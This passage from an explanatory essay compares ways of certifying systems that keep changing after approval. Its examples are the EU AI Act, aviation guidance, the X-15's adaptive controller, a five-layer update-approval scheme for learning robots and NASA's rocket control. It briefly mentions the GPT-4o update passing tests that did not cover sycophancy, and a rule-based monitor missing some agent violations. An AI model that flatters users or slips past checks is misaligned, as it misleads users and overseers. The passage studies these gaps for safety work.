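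The European scheme differs from the American one mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews each plan before the device goes on sale, whereas for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider therefore decides which future changes to declare and whether its evidence for them is sufficient. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but a poorly chosen range of permitted changes could be in use for some time before anyone outside the company reviews it.

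There is no record yet of how well this works. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The definition also leaves unclear what "planned" means. A provider might declare that its system "will continue to improve from user feedback", which describes the GPT-4o update and almost any other. A description is informative only if someone could use it to reject a change. If regulators accept statements as broad as this one, the exception will cover nearly every change.

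### Learning before approval and learning in service

Aviation authorities have so far been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, and leaves learning during service for later work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety makes the same distinction between "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and "learning" AI, which continues to change.

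A developer can still improve a frozen model by training a new version on the ground and seeking approval for it. Each certificate then covers one version, which is simplest for the certifier. This arrangement suits aviation, where manufacturers already submit design changes for approval.

Frozen systems are hard to separate from ones that keep changing. The MH-96 could be called frozen because it followed the same program on every flight, yet its gain changed from moment to moment. A neural network that keeps adjusting its weights by a fixed formula could be called frozen for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they noted that a learning agent can count as a single rule with a long memory.

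It seems more useful for an aviation authority to determine how much of a system can change and whether anyone can analyze the results. The MH-96 had one gain for each of three axes, each with a known minimum and maximum, so engineers can study it with ordinary mathematics. NASA reports that an early twentieth-century technique for predicting when a control system will oscillate explained the X-15's oscillation, which modern designers might have missed if they had relied on simulation alone. No comparable technique exists for a network with billions of changing weights.

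### Approving updates to robots

Humanoid robots may need to work for years in homes and factories that keep changing. Nguyen and colleagues find three gaps in certification for robots that learn during that time.

- Robot safety standards assume that a machine's behavior stays fixed once it is certified. They give no clear way to recertify a machine that changes.
- There is no agreed method for auditing a change afterward. An audit would need a record of what changed and what effect it had.
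- It is unclear who is responsible when a robot hurts somebody through behavior that it developed after sale.

They argue that the question of responsibility depends on the other two, because a court would need both a record of the change and a standard to compare it with. They list the manufacturer, the operator and the mechanism that changed the robot as those who might be responsible. Only the first two can pay compensation, so in practice the dispute would be between them.

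Their proposal is to make the update the unit of approval, in place of the single action. An interlock approves or blocks each order to the valve, whereas their scheme examines each proposed change to the robot before the robot starts to use it. The full scheme has five layers:

1. A limit on how far one update may move the robot from its current state.
2. A trial in a simulator or in a learned model of the world.
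3. A check that the update makes no protected safety skill worse.
4. A check that the robot's goals still match what its operators and users want.
5. Limits set by people, who can pause all updates, restore an earlier version, and mark some components as unchangeable.

An update has to pass the first four in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. The last one continues to apply after the robot adopts the update. Below all of these, Nguyen and colleagues put a physical safeguard, such as a separate program that detects an unavoidable fall and makes the robot land less dangerously.

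The permitted size of an update can vary with the evidence. Suppose a technician replaces a robot's gripper. The robot learned to grasp with the old one, so its predictions are now uncertain, and the first layer should allow only small corrections. As the robot gains experience with the new gripper and its predictions improve, the same layer can allow larger corrections.

Nguyen and colleagues introduce a check on protected skills, which they say no existing humanoid robot has. It would reject an update that made a robot faster on average but worse at stopping when a child ran in front of it. But somebody has to list the protected skills. If stopping for children isn't on the list, the update passes, just as GPT-4o passed a set of tests that didn't include sycophancy.

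The trial in simulation can also miss changes in the robot's body. Shao and colleagues found that software agents can become less safe through their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and Nguyen and colleagues add the body as a fifth route for robots. As joints wear and sensors drift, the robot's model of its own body becomes inaccurate. The simulator relies on that model, so an update may pass the trial even though the real robot can't carry it out safely. Certifiers would have to check the model regularly too, even when the robot had learned nothing new.

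Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a program could enforce written safety standards on proposed updates. They point to ShieldAgent, which checks the behavior of other software agents against explicit rules and detects 90.1% of violations. That rate is good for a monitor that supplements other safeguards, but it would be poor for a check that decides whether to allow each of hundreds of updates to a robot, because missed violations would accumulate.

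Approving updates one at a time also misses the problem seen with the two linked tanks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a badly timed update to one component can destabilize a robot even if each update was acceptable by itself.

These arrangements certify quite different things:

| Arrangement | What it approves | What a later change needs |
|---|---|---|
| X-15 acceptance tests | A fixed method of changing the gain | Nothing, while the method stays the same |
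| OpenAI's release process in 2025 | One version | The company's own tests |
| US plan for a medical device | One version, a set of planned changes, and a method for making them | Consistency with the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One version and the changes specified in advance | A new assessment if the modification is substantial |
| European aviation guidance of 2024 | One version with a frozen model | Approval of the new version |
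| Proposal by Nguyen and colleagues | Each update | Passing four checks, within limits that people set |

The American plan comes closest to certifying an update process that a regulator has examined. It depends on a company that takes responsibility for the device, keeps records, and can face penalties. An agent that rewrites its own tools during a task has no such company unless its developer takes on that role.

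### Frozen systems and what they cost

The best argument for freezing a system is that earlier evidence about it still applies. A thousand hours of safe operation are evidence about the next hour only if the same system is still running in similar conditions. If every copy is identical, engineers can also learn from an accident in one place what to fix in all of them.

Engineers on the X-15 program added and moved switches over the years until the three airplanes had different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. Jeb Orr of Draper Laboratory, who worked on NASA's review of an X-15 accident, judged that these differences were fine on 99% of flights but confusing when things went wrong. On the accident flight, an important instrument had two modes, and the lack of a clear sign of which one was in use contributed to the accident. A thousand robots that each learned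 from their own surroundings would differ far more than three airplanes, and an operator who knew one well might misjudge another.

Freezing a system also protects it from faulty or malicious updates, and nobody has to secure an update approval process.

But a frozen system can become less safe as its surroundings change. Nguyen and colleagues describe robots whose performance may decline because their bodies wear out, their users want different things, or they encounter new objects. A medical program trained on images from one scanner may do worse when a hospital buys another. The software hasn't changed since its approval, but the conditions in its certificate no longer hold. A ban on changes also prevents anyone from fixing security flaws.

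NASA faced this choice again with the Space Launch System, its large rocket for missions to the Moon. Its engineers say that if they knew everything about the rocket and its environment, they could choose the best fixed gain before launch and wouldn't need adaptation. They don't, and rockets sometimes fail in unexpected ways. NASA reviewed launch vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002 and found that better guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40% of those that began with some other malfunction. That estimate covers other technologies besides adaptive control, but it suggests that relying on fixed controllers leads to the loss of some rockets.

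They kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part. This part makes the controller respond more strongly if the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and less strongly if oscillations appear at unwanted frequencies. The MH-96 routinely pushed its gain toward the edge of instability, while the adaptive part of the newer design is meant to help when the fixed settings aren't working well enough.

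NASA's engineers also chose a method simple enough to analyze with standard measures of stability. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion, over more than 100 trajectories, including extreme conditions. Like the X-15's engineers, they were testing the method of adaptation, but they had also studied the accident and could look for the same faults.

The drawbacks of freezing a system depend largely on how quickly it can be replaced. About five days passed between the start of the GPT-4o release and the end of the rollback, and ChatGPT kept working throughout. For a product like that, a frozen model with a good replacement procedure seems better than a model that retrains itself without review. A rocket that loses part of its control system has only seconds to adapt, which is too little time for anyone to approve a new version, so engineers have to certify the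 method of adapting before launch or do without it.
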